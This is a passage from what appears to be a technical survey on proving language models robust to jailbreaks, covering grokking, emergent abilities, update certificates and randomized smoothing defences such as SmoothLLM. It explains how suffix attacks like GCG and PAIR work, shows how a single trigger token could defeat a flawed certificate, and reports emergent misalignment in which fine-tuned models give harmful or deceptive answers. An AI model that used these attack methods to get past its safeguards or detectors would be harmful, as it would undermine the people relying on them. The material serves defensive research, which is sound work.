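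Shallow training is only part of the explanation. Klerings and colleagues found that the deeper training proposed by Qi and colleagues did not remove the weakness to changes in grammar. They traced this weakness to training data dominated by commands, and to an internal feature that responds to commands. When they strengthened this feature in Gemma-2-2B, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered when the request was not phrased as a command. They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B base model on safety examples with varied grammar. Harmful requests phrased as conditionals succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 85% after training on commands alone, but the success rate for plain commands rose from 0% to 23%.

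In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) studied a different weakness, which is that refusals can depend on a small set of neurons. They gradually switched those neurons off while training the model to stay safe without them. This made four models more resistant to a broad range of prompt attacks and reduced the success of some by up to 90%, even though the training included no examples of those attacks. The models still read discrete tokens, so discreteness alone can't explain the original failure rates.

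Discreteness does explain why these improvements are hard to turn into a proof. Training can make harmful replies rarer, but the smallest edit is still a whole token, and a certificate has to cover every edit within its radius. If one in a million substitutions in a 100-token request still produced a jailbreak, about ten of the request's 10 million neighbours would be successful attacks. A test of 1,000 random substitutions would have only a 0.1% chance of finding any of them.

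## Do grokking and other sudden changes in training undermine guarantees?

A certificate covers a model with fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it no longer applies if a developer trains the model further. This would matter less if behaviour always changed slowly and predictably during training, because tests of one version would then be good evidence about the next. But behaviour sometimes changes quickly after a long period without visible progress, and grokking is the best-known example.

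### Accuracy that arrives late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables of arithmetic results. One task was division modulo 97, in which every result is a whole number from 0 to 96. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 5 is close to 6. The network trained on half of the table and was tested on the other half.

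The network got nearly all of the training half right within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the test half for the first 100,000 steps, but was nearly perfect on it after about a million. Anyone who tested the network at step 50,000 would probably have concluded that it had memorised the training half and learned nothing general.

The timing of grokking is hard to predict. On another task, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The timing also varies by chance. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports five runs of a two-layer network that differed only in their random seed. Four generalised, after 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps, and the fifth didn't within its training budget. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking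 on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, so it isn't an inevitable stage of training.

### Gradual changes before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model generalised after around 10,000 steps.

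The finished network places each number on several circles and adds numbers by adding angles. It scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b with a weighted sum of five waves,

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

All five waves peak when c is the correct answer, and they partly cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues then took checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and computed the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) for each one, first using only these five waves and then with the five waves removed. Both losses are progress measures, meaning they change fairly smoothly and begin to change before the visible jump.

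| Steps | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs without using the five waves | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It relies more and more on the five waves | High and flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the weights that stored memorised answers | Drops suddenly |

Even the jump in accuracy is gradual from one step to the next. If accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% over the 4,600 steps of the last phase, the average rise was about 0.02 percentage points per step. A tight bound on the change per step could therefore hold and still allow behaviour to reverse within a few thousand steps. Grokking is consistent with smoothness over training time, but it shows that a flat curve is poor evidence that later training won't bring a large change.

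Progress measures would be a better guide if developers had them in advance. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five waves, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as the usual procedure. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen.

### Jumps created by the metric

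Similar jumps seem to occur between models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If a dangerous ability emerged this way, a safety case based on tests of a smaller model could miss it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p²⁰.

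| Accuracy per token | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per token rises steadily here, but the model seems to acquire the ability suddenly. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would score zero about a third of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When they instead scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, its scores improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance on the original metric.

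They don't claim that real jumps are impossible. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some discontinuities persist under continuous metrics. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two distinct groups. The objection also doesn't apply to grokking, because in the modular addition experiment the loss, which is continuous, also dropped suddenly.

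The smooth metric is better for forecasting, but a safety guarantee may have to cover the all-or-nothing one. If a plan for an attack works only when all 20 steps are right, the danger depends on p²⁰, where p is the chance of getting each step right, and a modest improvement in p can make the plan practical. Refusals have a similar threshold when software always picks the most likely token. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces sharp jumps during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to the softmax step, because the jumps persisted when the embeddings were frozen.

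### What an update does to a certificate

Grokking is a rapid change in behaviour over training steps, whereas a jailbreak is a rapid change over inputs with the weights fixed. A valid certificate for a deployed model stays valid no matter how suddenly that model acquired its behaviour or how suddenly a later version might lose it, but the later version needs its own certificate.

A developer can sometimes carry the old one over. In a margin certificate, the winner's lead at distance d is at least m − 2Kd. If the update changes each score by at most δ at every input within the certified radius, it reduces that lead by at most 2δ. The certificate therefore still holds for

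d < (m − 2δ) / (2K).

With m = 0.8 and K = 1, as in the two-coordinate example, the original radius is 0.4. An update with δ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.3, and one with δ = 0.4 reduces it to zero. The same argument works for a certificate from running the model on every one-token variant of a prompt. If the smallest margin among the 10 million variants is more than 2δ, the developer doesn't have to run them all again. However, it is hard to prove that the bound δ holds for every variant without running the new model on each.

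### A correct model has to be sensitive

As with the bomb and cake questions, a model that adds correctly can't be smooth everywhere. Replacing either number in a sum with a different one always changes the correct answer. Each pair has 224 neighbours at Hamming distance 1, so a certificate of radius 1 at a pair that the network answers correctly would prove that the network is wrong on all 224.

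More generally, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of at least p on every pair. When one number changes, the probability of the old answer must fall from at least p to at most 1 − p, so the Lipschitz constant K of that probability is at least 2p − 1. A model with p = 0.99 needs K to be at least 0.98, and if K is only 0.1, p can be at most 0.55. A model that gives all 113 answers equal probability has K = 0 but is right less than 1% of the time.

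PARITY has the same requirement for longer inputs. In both tasks, learning the correct rule makes the model more sensitive, so keeping K small throughout training would prevent the model from learning that rule.

The trained network meets this requirement using smooth functions. A cosine never has a slope steeper than 1, but the network places consecutive numbers far apart on its circles. For k = 52, adding 1 turns the angle by 166 degrees. If the five waves had equal weight and a height of 1, the correct answer would score 5, and its score would fall to about −2 if one input increased by 1. The computation can therefore be smooth between embeddings even though the answer changes from one token to the next.

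A safety certificate should therefore cover only input changes that should not affect the answer, such as a typing error or a meaningless suffix.

### Robustness that seemed to appear late

Grokking has also raised the hope that long training might make networks smoother around the inputs that matter. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) kept training networks long after their test accuracy had levelled off, and tested them against attacks along the way. An image classifier began to resist small changes to its input after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000, it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on ordinary ones. A small GPT model trained on Shakespeare became more resistant to attacks on its token embeddings.

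Humayun and colleagues explained this geometrically. Many networks divide the input space into a large number of regions and compute a different linear function in each. Late in training, the boundaries between regions moved away from the data and towards the places where the network's decision changes. The network's overall function therefore became smoother around the data and steeper elsewhere. The effect disappeared or came much later when the networks used batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales values inside the network.

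Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the curves but found that the attack was failing for numerical reasons. The attack used the gradient of the loss to find harmful changes. With very long training, the correct class's score can exceed the others by so much that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the other classes' exponentials to zero, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. When they rescaled the scores before attacking, or used a stronger standard attack, practically none of the overtrained image classifier's robustness remained.

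In smaller networks, more precise arithmetic or a change to the training algorithm prevented the late rise. Some of these networks kept a little robustness against the stronger attacks, but only after their training had become unstable. The experiments used image classifiers, so they don't directly test the small GPT, but Van den Beemt and colleagues expect that modern architectures won't show the effect under strong attacks. A rising score against a fixed attack may only mean that the attack has stopped working.

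### Sudden misalignment during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment more directly threatens guarantees that carry over from one model version to the next. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, makes a model give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, and so did two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, in both of their runs. Three other open models became misaligned in only one run. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment barely changed until step 8 of about 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task, and then deteriorated sharply. They cite a similar finding by Arnold and Lörch (2025) that alignment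 deteriorates last.

Stopping early therefore avoids most of the damage, but the right time to stop varies between runs. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so a developer who relied on the first run would have stopped the second too late. The absence of significant misalignment is also a statistical finding from 720 sampled completions, which could miss a rare failure.

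An internal warning sign of sudden changes would help. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported one, a sharp turn in the direction in which the weights move. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for this turn in *An Emergent Mirage*, where they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The turn appeared in the first round of risky training but not in the later rounds, and it did not consistently track the model's behaviour. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but this effect largely disappeared when the safe answers were about as long as the risky ones.

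Other work tries to predict the outcome before or during training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites a measure by Hennick and Corlouer that gives early warning of one class of transition. A guarantee based on any such signal would also need a bound on how often the signal fails.

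Ordinary training can also weaken safety without any sudden transition. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often successive versions of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. One branch of training produced a chat model (Instruct) and the other a reasoning model (Think).

| Branch and test set | Before safety training | After training on example answers | Final model |
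|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct, AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think, SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think, AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

On AILuminate, the chat model's unsafe rate doubled between the middle and final stages. A developer who tested only the middle version would have underestimated the final model's unsafe rate.

### How far can one update move behaviour?

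The most direct approach is to limit the change in the weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within a declared size, which an outsider can check without seeing the weights. These proofs cover only the weights. Bounding the change in the model's output also requires a Lipschitz constant L over weights instead of inputs, so that an update of size ε changes the output by at most Lε. The paper warns that this bound can be conservative.

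Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for a large region around the current weights in which every possible model is certified to meet a required standard on a given task. If later training takes the weights outside this region, they move the weights back inside, so the guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. They tested this on tasks including image and hate speech classification. However, the standard concerns average performance, so a model inside the region can still fail on particular inputs.

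Many deployed models store each weight as one of a small set of values, so changes to their weights are discrete too. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) therefore specifies which weights may change and to which values. It then bounds how much all the permitted changes together can reduce the gap in score between the top token and each other token.

Developers can also measure the change in behaviour directly. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, describe a method in which developers declare before training which inputs an update should affect, then measure leakage, the share of decisions that change on all other inputs. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, 9.9% of its decisions on other subjects changed. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by only about one percentage point, so an accuracy test would have missed most of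 the changes.

They also prove that a decision can change only if the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the probabilities of the old model's two most likely options. This minimum is 0.32 when those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.0008 when they are 0.52 and 0.48. Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed the average divergence. Penalising divergence from the old model during training reduced leakage enough to certify, for many updates, that at most 5% of decisions outside the declared area had changed.

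These limits add up over successive updates. If each update may change 2% of decisions outside its declared area, ten updates may change 20%, and after 50 the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The certificates also cover only short decisions such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, processing prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11–21% of responses even when the model stayed the same, and no update was certified. A certificate also limits only the share of ordinary traffic affected, so the permitted 5% could include exactly the prompts that an attacker would choose.

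## Can a text model be made smooth by design?

A certificate for text needs a score that changes little when a few tokens change, and ordinary training doesn't provide one. To get one, some researchers build a classifier from layers simple enough to let them bound the effect of an edit. Others average an existing model's answers over many randomly altered copies of the text, which makes the averaged score smooth even if the model's own score isn't.

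### A classifier with a known constant

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, the first method to compute a Lipschitz constant in edit distance for a convolutional text classifier. This kind of classifier, much simpler than a transformer, turns each character into a vector and slides a window of 5 or 10 characters along the text. At each position, it combines the vectors in the window and sets negative results to zero. It then adds the results from all positions and uses the total to compute a score for each class.

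LipsLev follows a single edit through these steps:

1. The edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character vector. This changes the sequence by at most M(E), which is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
2. A window of width q covers each vector q times and multiplies it by a different matrix each time. The change grows by a factor of at most M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖.
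3. Setting negative numbers to zero and adding up the positions cannot enlarge the change.
4. The lead of class y over class z depends on the difference between their weight vectors, which multiplies the change by at most ‖w_y − w_z‖.

One edit therefore changes the lead by at most

G = ‖w_y − w_z‖ × M(K) × M(E),

and the certified radius is the lead divided by G, rounded down. If the three factors are 2, 0.8 and 1.5, then G is 2.4, and a lead of 5 certifies two edits.

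Edit distance has no meaning for the sequences of vectors between layers, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared those sequences using ERP distance. It adds the vector's length for each insertion or deletion, and the distance between the two vectors for each substitution. Inserting a character shifts the later ones, which defeats certificates that compare texts position by position. It causes no trouble here because the total over all windows doesn't depend on where each window sits.

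During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps the constant of the whole network at 1 or below. The table shows results on four test sets for the version with the most texts certified for one edit. The third column comes from running the classifier on every possible one-character edit.

| Test set | Correct | Correct after any one edit | Certified for 1 edit | Certified for 2 edits |
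|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

Computing the certificate takes one run of the model and at most about 0.01 seconds, while checking every one-character edit took 2 seconds per text on SST-2 and 16 minutes on Fake-News. But the bound is loose. On AG-News it certifies 38.8% of the texts, although 62.1% would withstand any single edit.

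Limiting the constant also lowers accuracy. On held-out SST-2 sentences, the same kind of network reached 86–89% without the limit and 63–67% with it. Always giving the more common answer scores about 56%. The unlimited networks had constants between 129 and 2,850, and none of their answers could be certified. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried penalising a large constant instead of forbidding it. With a strong penalty, one version was right 56% of the time, and nearly all of its correct answers could be certified because its output barely changed with the input.

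The method is difficult to extend to language models because a tokenizer can turn a one-character edit into several changed tokens, and because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant to multiply with those of the other layers.

### One edit can reverse the meaning

A radius of one or two edits can include a text with the opposite meaning and leave out an ordinary paraphrase. Changing one character turns "The brakes are now safe" into "The brakes are not safe", and adding "not" to a sentence is one word edit. "The film was dull" and "I found the movie boring" mean nearly the same, but they are five word edits apart.

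This limits how large a certificate should be. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, define K as the smallest number of tokens whose information one must remove to make a request harmless. A detector that is always right must change its verdict for some set of K edits, so its radius is at most K − 1. They estimated K by hand for 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, and the average limit was 2.12 edits. For "How do I make a bomb?" K is 1, so the limit is zero. A detector with a larger radius for this request would also flag the same question about cake.

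A better way of counting edits would not solve this for every task. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares "I am happy" with "I am sad". A program that identifies sentence structure should treat the two alike, but one that identifies emotions should distinguish them.

### Measuring distance inside the model

Sun and colleagues therefore measure distance between the vectors that two texts produce at one of the model's hidden layers. They divide the difference in loss between two examples by this distance. An example's volatility is the average of this ratio over randomly chosen examples that get a different output. A model is ε-knowledge continuous if the average volatility of all examples is below ε. This resembles a Lipschitz condition with an average in place of the maximum.

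Their main theorem concerns random examples that lie within distance δ of a chosen group A in the hidden layer. For an unbounded hidden space, it limits the chance that such an example's loss differs by more than η on average to

εδ / (η(1 − P(A))),

where P(A) is the share of all examples that belong to the group. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5, η = 1 and a very small group, the limit is about 5%.

The formula fails for small groups because they barely affect an average. Suppose 99% of examples lie close together and have a loss of 0. Another 0.5% lie at distance 1, also with a loss of 0, and the last 0.5% lie 0.1 further out, with a loss of 1. The average volatility is then just under 0.01. For the middle group, with δ and η both 0.5, the formula gives a limit of about 1%, but half of the examples within that distance have a loss of 1.

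Even a corrected bound would cover only random examples, not prompts that an attacker picks. Sun and colleagues say that their definition deliberately ignores atypical examples, since many strings of characters have no correct label. It is also hard to tell which texts the radius covers, as it is for a ball around an embedding. So a user who knows the radius cannot conclude that any particular edit is harmless.

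Knowledge continuity is more useful as a training aid. Average volatility alone explained 35% of the variation between models in the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. When Sun and colleagues penalised volatility while training GPT-2 to classify film reviews, its accuracy under that attack rose from 63.9% to 87.8%, and its ordinary accuracy did not fall.

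### Averaging over randomly hidden tokens

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of a model's layers. In the version that hides tokens, the software keeps k of the N tokens at random, runs the model on what is left, and repeats this many times. The smoothed model gives the majority answer.

Suppose an attacker replaces R of the N tokens. If all R changed positions happen to be hidden, the model sees exactly the same input as before. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the k visible tokens, and C(N − R, k) of them avoid every changed position, so this happens with probability

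P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k).

Let a be the probability of some answer in these cases, and let b and b′ be its probability in the remaining cases, before and after the attack. The smoothed probabilities are

p = Pa + (1 − P)b and p′ = Pa + (1 − P)b′.

The two smoothed scores differ by (1 − P)(b − b′), which is at most 1 − P. For a single substitution, 1 − P equals k/N. Under Hamming distance, the smoothed score of any model therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most k/N. If the model receives 10 of 100 tokens, the constant is at most 0.1.

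An attack can lower the top answer's probability p_A by 1 − P and raise its rival's p_B by the same amount. The answer is therefore safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P).

Suppose the model chooses between two answers on a 100-token prompt, and the top answer has a probability of 0.95. The two probabilities differ by 0.9, so P must exceed 0.55.

- With 10 visible tokens, P is 0.58 for five changed tokens and 0.52 for six, so the certified radius is 5.
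- With 30 visible tokens, P is 0.70 for one changed token and 0.49 for two, so the radius is 1.
- With 50 visible tokens, P is already down to 0.50 for one changed token, so the method certifies nothing.

A model given only a tenth of a prompt will often miss the words that matter, so a probability of 0.95 is hard to reach. Short prompts make this worse. Certifying one edit in a 12-token request at the same probability limits the model to at most five tokens. The small constant also prevents the smoothed model from being confident about both members of a pair like "bomb" and "cake".

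The derivation covers only substitutions. A developer can extend it to suffixes by adding filler tokens to the end of every prompt and treating a suffix as a replacement for them. With 100 ordinary tokens and 20 fillers, a 20-token suffix changes 20 of 120 positions. P stays above 0.55 only if the model receives no more than three of the 120 tokens.

### A certificate with the wrong condition

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this method to Llama-3-8B. They always keep the system prompt and chat template visible, hide part of the user's tokens by blocking attention to them, and train the model to recognise harmful requests from the remainder. Their theorem states the condition as

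p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P.

The inequality in the theorem is too weak. The proof correctly derives 2(1 − P), which equals 2 − 2P, but then equates this with the theorem's inequality. The algorithm also uses the weaker version.

Changing one token can flip the majority answer on a prompt that the printed condition would certify for four edits. Suppose a model sees 50 of 100 tokens and refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and all its failures occur when token 17 is hidden. The attacker replaces token 17 with a trigger that makes the model comply whenever the trigger is visible. The model now refuses only in the 45% of cases where the trigger is hidden and it would have refused before, so the majority answer changes to compliance.

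The table compares the median radius that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius the correct condition allows even for a model that is always right. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
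| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |

The printed condition doesn't fully explain the reported figures either. With the 100,000 random samples Cheng and colleagues used, the condition allows at most 7 edits when the model keeps 70% of the tokens and at most 13 when it keeps half.

The defence may still work well in practice. With 70% of tokens kept, it reduced the success rate of the suffix attack GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%. But this result covers only one attack, and the defence has no certificate at this setting.

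*CluCERT* includes the factor of 2 but multiplies 1 − P by a number γ between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how well synonyms preserve the original words' meaning. For an arbitrary model, the bound is guaranteed to hold only if γ = 1. The method also groups the altered copies by meaning and counts only the largest group's votes, but the bound applies to the votes of all copies. If the largest group holds half of the copies, a shift of 0.1 among all copies can become a shift of 0.2 within the group.

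### Certificates of about two edits

Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector, a language model instructed to decide whether a prompt is harmful. Their defence, called DiffTextPure in an earlier version of the paper, randomly alters copies of the prompt and has a language model repair them before the detector reads them. The detector's score is the share of these copies that it classes as harmful.

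In one version, the software masks each token independently with probability β. The probability that all d changed tokens are masked is then βᵈ, which replaces P, so an attack can lower the score by at most 1 − βᵈ. In another version, it replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, which makes the worst case harder to compute but gives similar results.

With β = 0.1, one edit could lower the score by 0.9, so a majority vote would certify nothing. Chen and colleagues instead flag a prompt if its score exceeds 0.000046, or 46 harmful verdicts per million copies. If the detector judges every altered copy of a request harmful, the request's score is 1. Four edits could lower that score to 0.0001, which is still above the threshold, but a fifth could take it below.

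With random replacement, the average radius on the 50 AdvBench requests was 2.02 substitutions for a GPT-4o detector and 1.54 for a Llama-3-8B detector. The GPT-4o figure is close to the hand-estimated limit of 2.12, which leaves little room for larger certificates on such short requests. Chen and colleagues then lengthened the requests by repeating them. With five repetitions, the estimated limit rose to 14.6, but the best average radius for the Llama detector was only 6.84.

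For suffix attacks, they added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and applied the noise only to tokens after the tenth. With β = 0.25, the average radius for the Llama detector was 6.41 substitutions among those tokens. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector withstands every six-token suffix. The optimised suffixes that researchers usually test are also longer, at about 20 tokens. With β = 1 the radius is infinite, but only because the noise replaces everything after the tenth token, including the rest of the request.

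All these figures depend on the very low threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 0.1 in six of their set-ups, the average radius fell to zero. A low threshold risks false alarms, since the noise will occasionally turn a harmless request into a harmful one. They chose the threshold using harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of ordinary chat questions, and warn that results on those prompts aren't an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

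Testing with attacks alone would have given a more favourable picture. Chen and colleagues strengthened an existing suffix attack by optimising it against the whole defended system. Against this attack, models with non-random defences refused at most 2% of harmful requests, while models with random defences refused 62–88%. Chen and colleagues doubt that the random defences are that robust, because a 20-token suffix can change what a request means and randomness makes attacks harder to optimise.

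### Adding noise to the embeddings

Counting replaced tokens treats a near-synonym and an unrelated word as equally large changes. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings can account for the size of a replacement. For a choice between two answers, averaging the model's output over this noise guarantees that the averaged model's answer stays the same if the embeddings move by less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry, p_A is the probability of the more likely answer under the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p_A = 0.95, the guaranteed distance is about 1.64σ.

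The noise level σ must be large for the guarantee to cover another token. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and 4,096 entries, and the nearest relevant token's embedding is at a right angle to the original, about 1.41 away. σ must then be at least 0.86. At that level, a typical noise vector is about 55 long, or 39 times the distance between the two tokens.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines the two methods by selecting a random subset of tokens and adding Gaussian noise to embeddings. Its certificate depends on how many tokens change and how far their embeddings move. The method handles suffixes up to a fixed length by padding the prompt with dummy tokens.

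In the example with 30 of 100 visible tokens, one substitution can move the score by up to 0.3 without noise. Adding noise reduces this effect. If the new embedding lies at distance σ from the old one, the noisy versions of the two embeddings have a total variation distance of 0.38, so a substitution can move the score by at most 0.3 × 0.38, or about 0.11. At a top probability of 0.95, this certifies three such substitutions instead of one. The gain shrinks as the distance grows, and an attacker can pick a distant token.

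Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to images and randomly replace tokens in the accompanying text. They tested this on memes in which the picture and the caption each seem safe but are harmful together. Certifying the picture and the caption separately is not enough, because an attacker who stays within both limits may still change the verdict on the pair. The paper's combined certificate covers simultaneous changes to both.

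The experiment used the same threshold of 0.000046 and averaged over about 100 memes for which at least one of the compared methods gave a certificate. The average text budget was 3.07 suffix tokens. When the attacker could replace any token in the caption, the average dropped to 0.33, compared with 1.02 for smoothing the text alone.

### What smoothing costs

Smoothing requires many runs of the model for each prompt. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 altered copies per meme, which took about 500 seconds on an H100 data-centre chip. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 samples and about 450 GPU-hours for their full set of tests. Chen and colleagues used a million samples per request. Using 10,000 instead would have lowered their average radius in the six set-ups from about 1.6 to 1.4.

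A million runs is still far fewer than it would take to check every one- and two-token substitution in a 100-token prompt. If the detector is reliable enough on noisy copies, those runs can cover all these variants.

But the certificate applies to the smoothed detector, so a developer who wants the guarantee must also average over many copies whenever a user sends a prompt. At the edge of the certified radius, the score may be only 46 in a million. If the developer saves money by running only 10,000 copies, the chance that at least one triggers the detector is about 37%, so the attack gets through about 63% of the time.

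## What if the proof assumes that the attack is fragile?

The smoothing certificates described so far hold for any model, but they need thousands of copies of each prompt to cover changes to a few tokens. Other defences need only about ten copies, or none, because their proofs also assume something about the attack. A proof may assume that the attack stops working once a few of its characters change, or that it only adds text around the harmful request.

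### SmoothLLM

Optimised suffixes are often brittle. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that GCG attacks succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. When they randomly changed 10% of the characters in the suffixes, the success rate fell below 1% for some kinds of noise.

Their defence uses this weakness:

1. The software makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a share q of the characters in each at random. It doesn't know where a suffix might begin, so the noise falls on the whole prompt.
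2. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or harmless.
3. If more than half of the answers are harmful, the software returns one of them. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

Let α be the probability that the answer to one noisy copy is harmless. The defence works if at least half of the answers are harmless, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

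| α for one copy | Defence works, 10 copies | Defence works, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | Almost 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.994 | Almost 1 |

Voting therefore helps only if a single noisy copy defeats the attack more than half the time. Below that rate, adding copies makes the defence worse.

### The k-unstable condition

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable. This means that the attack works as long as fewer than k of the suffix's characters change, and fails as soon as k or more do. α is then the probability that the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix. If the noise picks M of the prompt's m characters and the suffix has s characters, exactly i of the picked characters fall in the suffix with probability

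C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding this up for every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for replacements that happen to match the old character. (Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) in place of C(s, i), which is a mistake.)

The prompts in the Llama-2 attacks had 168 characters on average, 96 of them in the suffix. Suppose k is 8. If the noise replaces 10% of the prompt, or 16 characters, on average about nine of them fall in the suffix. α is then about 0.8, and ten copies defeat the attack more than 99% of the time. If the noise replaces only 5%, or eight characters, all eight have to fall in the suffix. α drops to about 0.01, and the defence almost never works.

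This condition is the opposite of smoothness. A k-unstable attack still works after k − 1 character changes and fails after one more, so changing a single character can switch the model from a harmful answer to a harmless one, the largest jump possible. An ordinary certificate requires the model's refusals to persist under small edits, whereas SmoothLLM requires its harmful answers to disappear under them. A model can have the first property around honest requests and the second around attacks, but the attacker chooses the attack and may pick one that isn't fragile.

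Taken literally, the condition is also very hard to meet. If an attacker has two working suffixes of the same length for the same request that differ in at least k places, neither is k-unstable. The software also can't check whether an incoming prompt meets the condition, so a developer can't know which prompts the guarantee covers.

Fluent attacks survive the noise much better than optimised suffixes do. On a standard set of harmful requests, SmoothLLM with ten copies and 5% noise cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 1%. It cut the success rate of PAIR, a rewriting attack, only from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also optimised suffixes against an approximation of the defended model, but these did no better than ordinary suffixes. As with other random defences, this may only mean that the randomness made the attack hard to optimise.

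The noise also makes answers to ordinary questions less accurate. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, replacing 5% of the characters lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 76.7% to 64.3%, even with 20 copies.

### Allowing some attacks to survive

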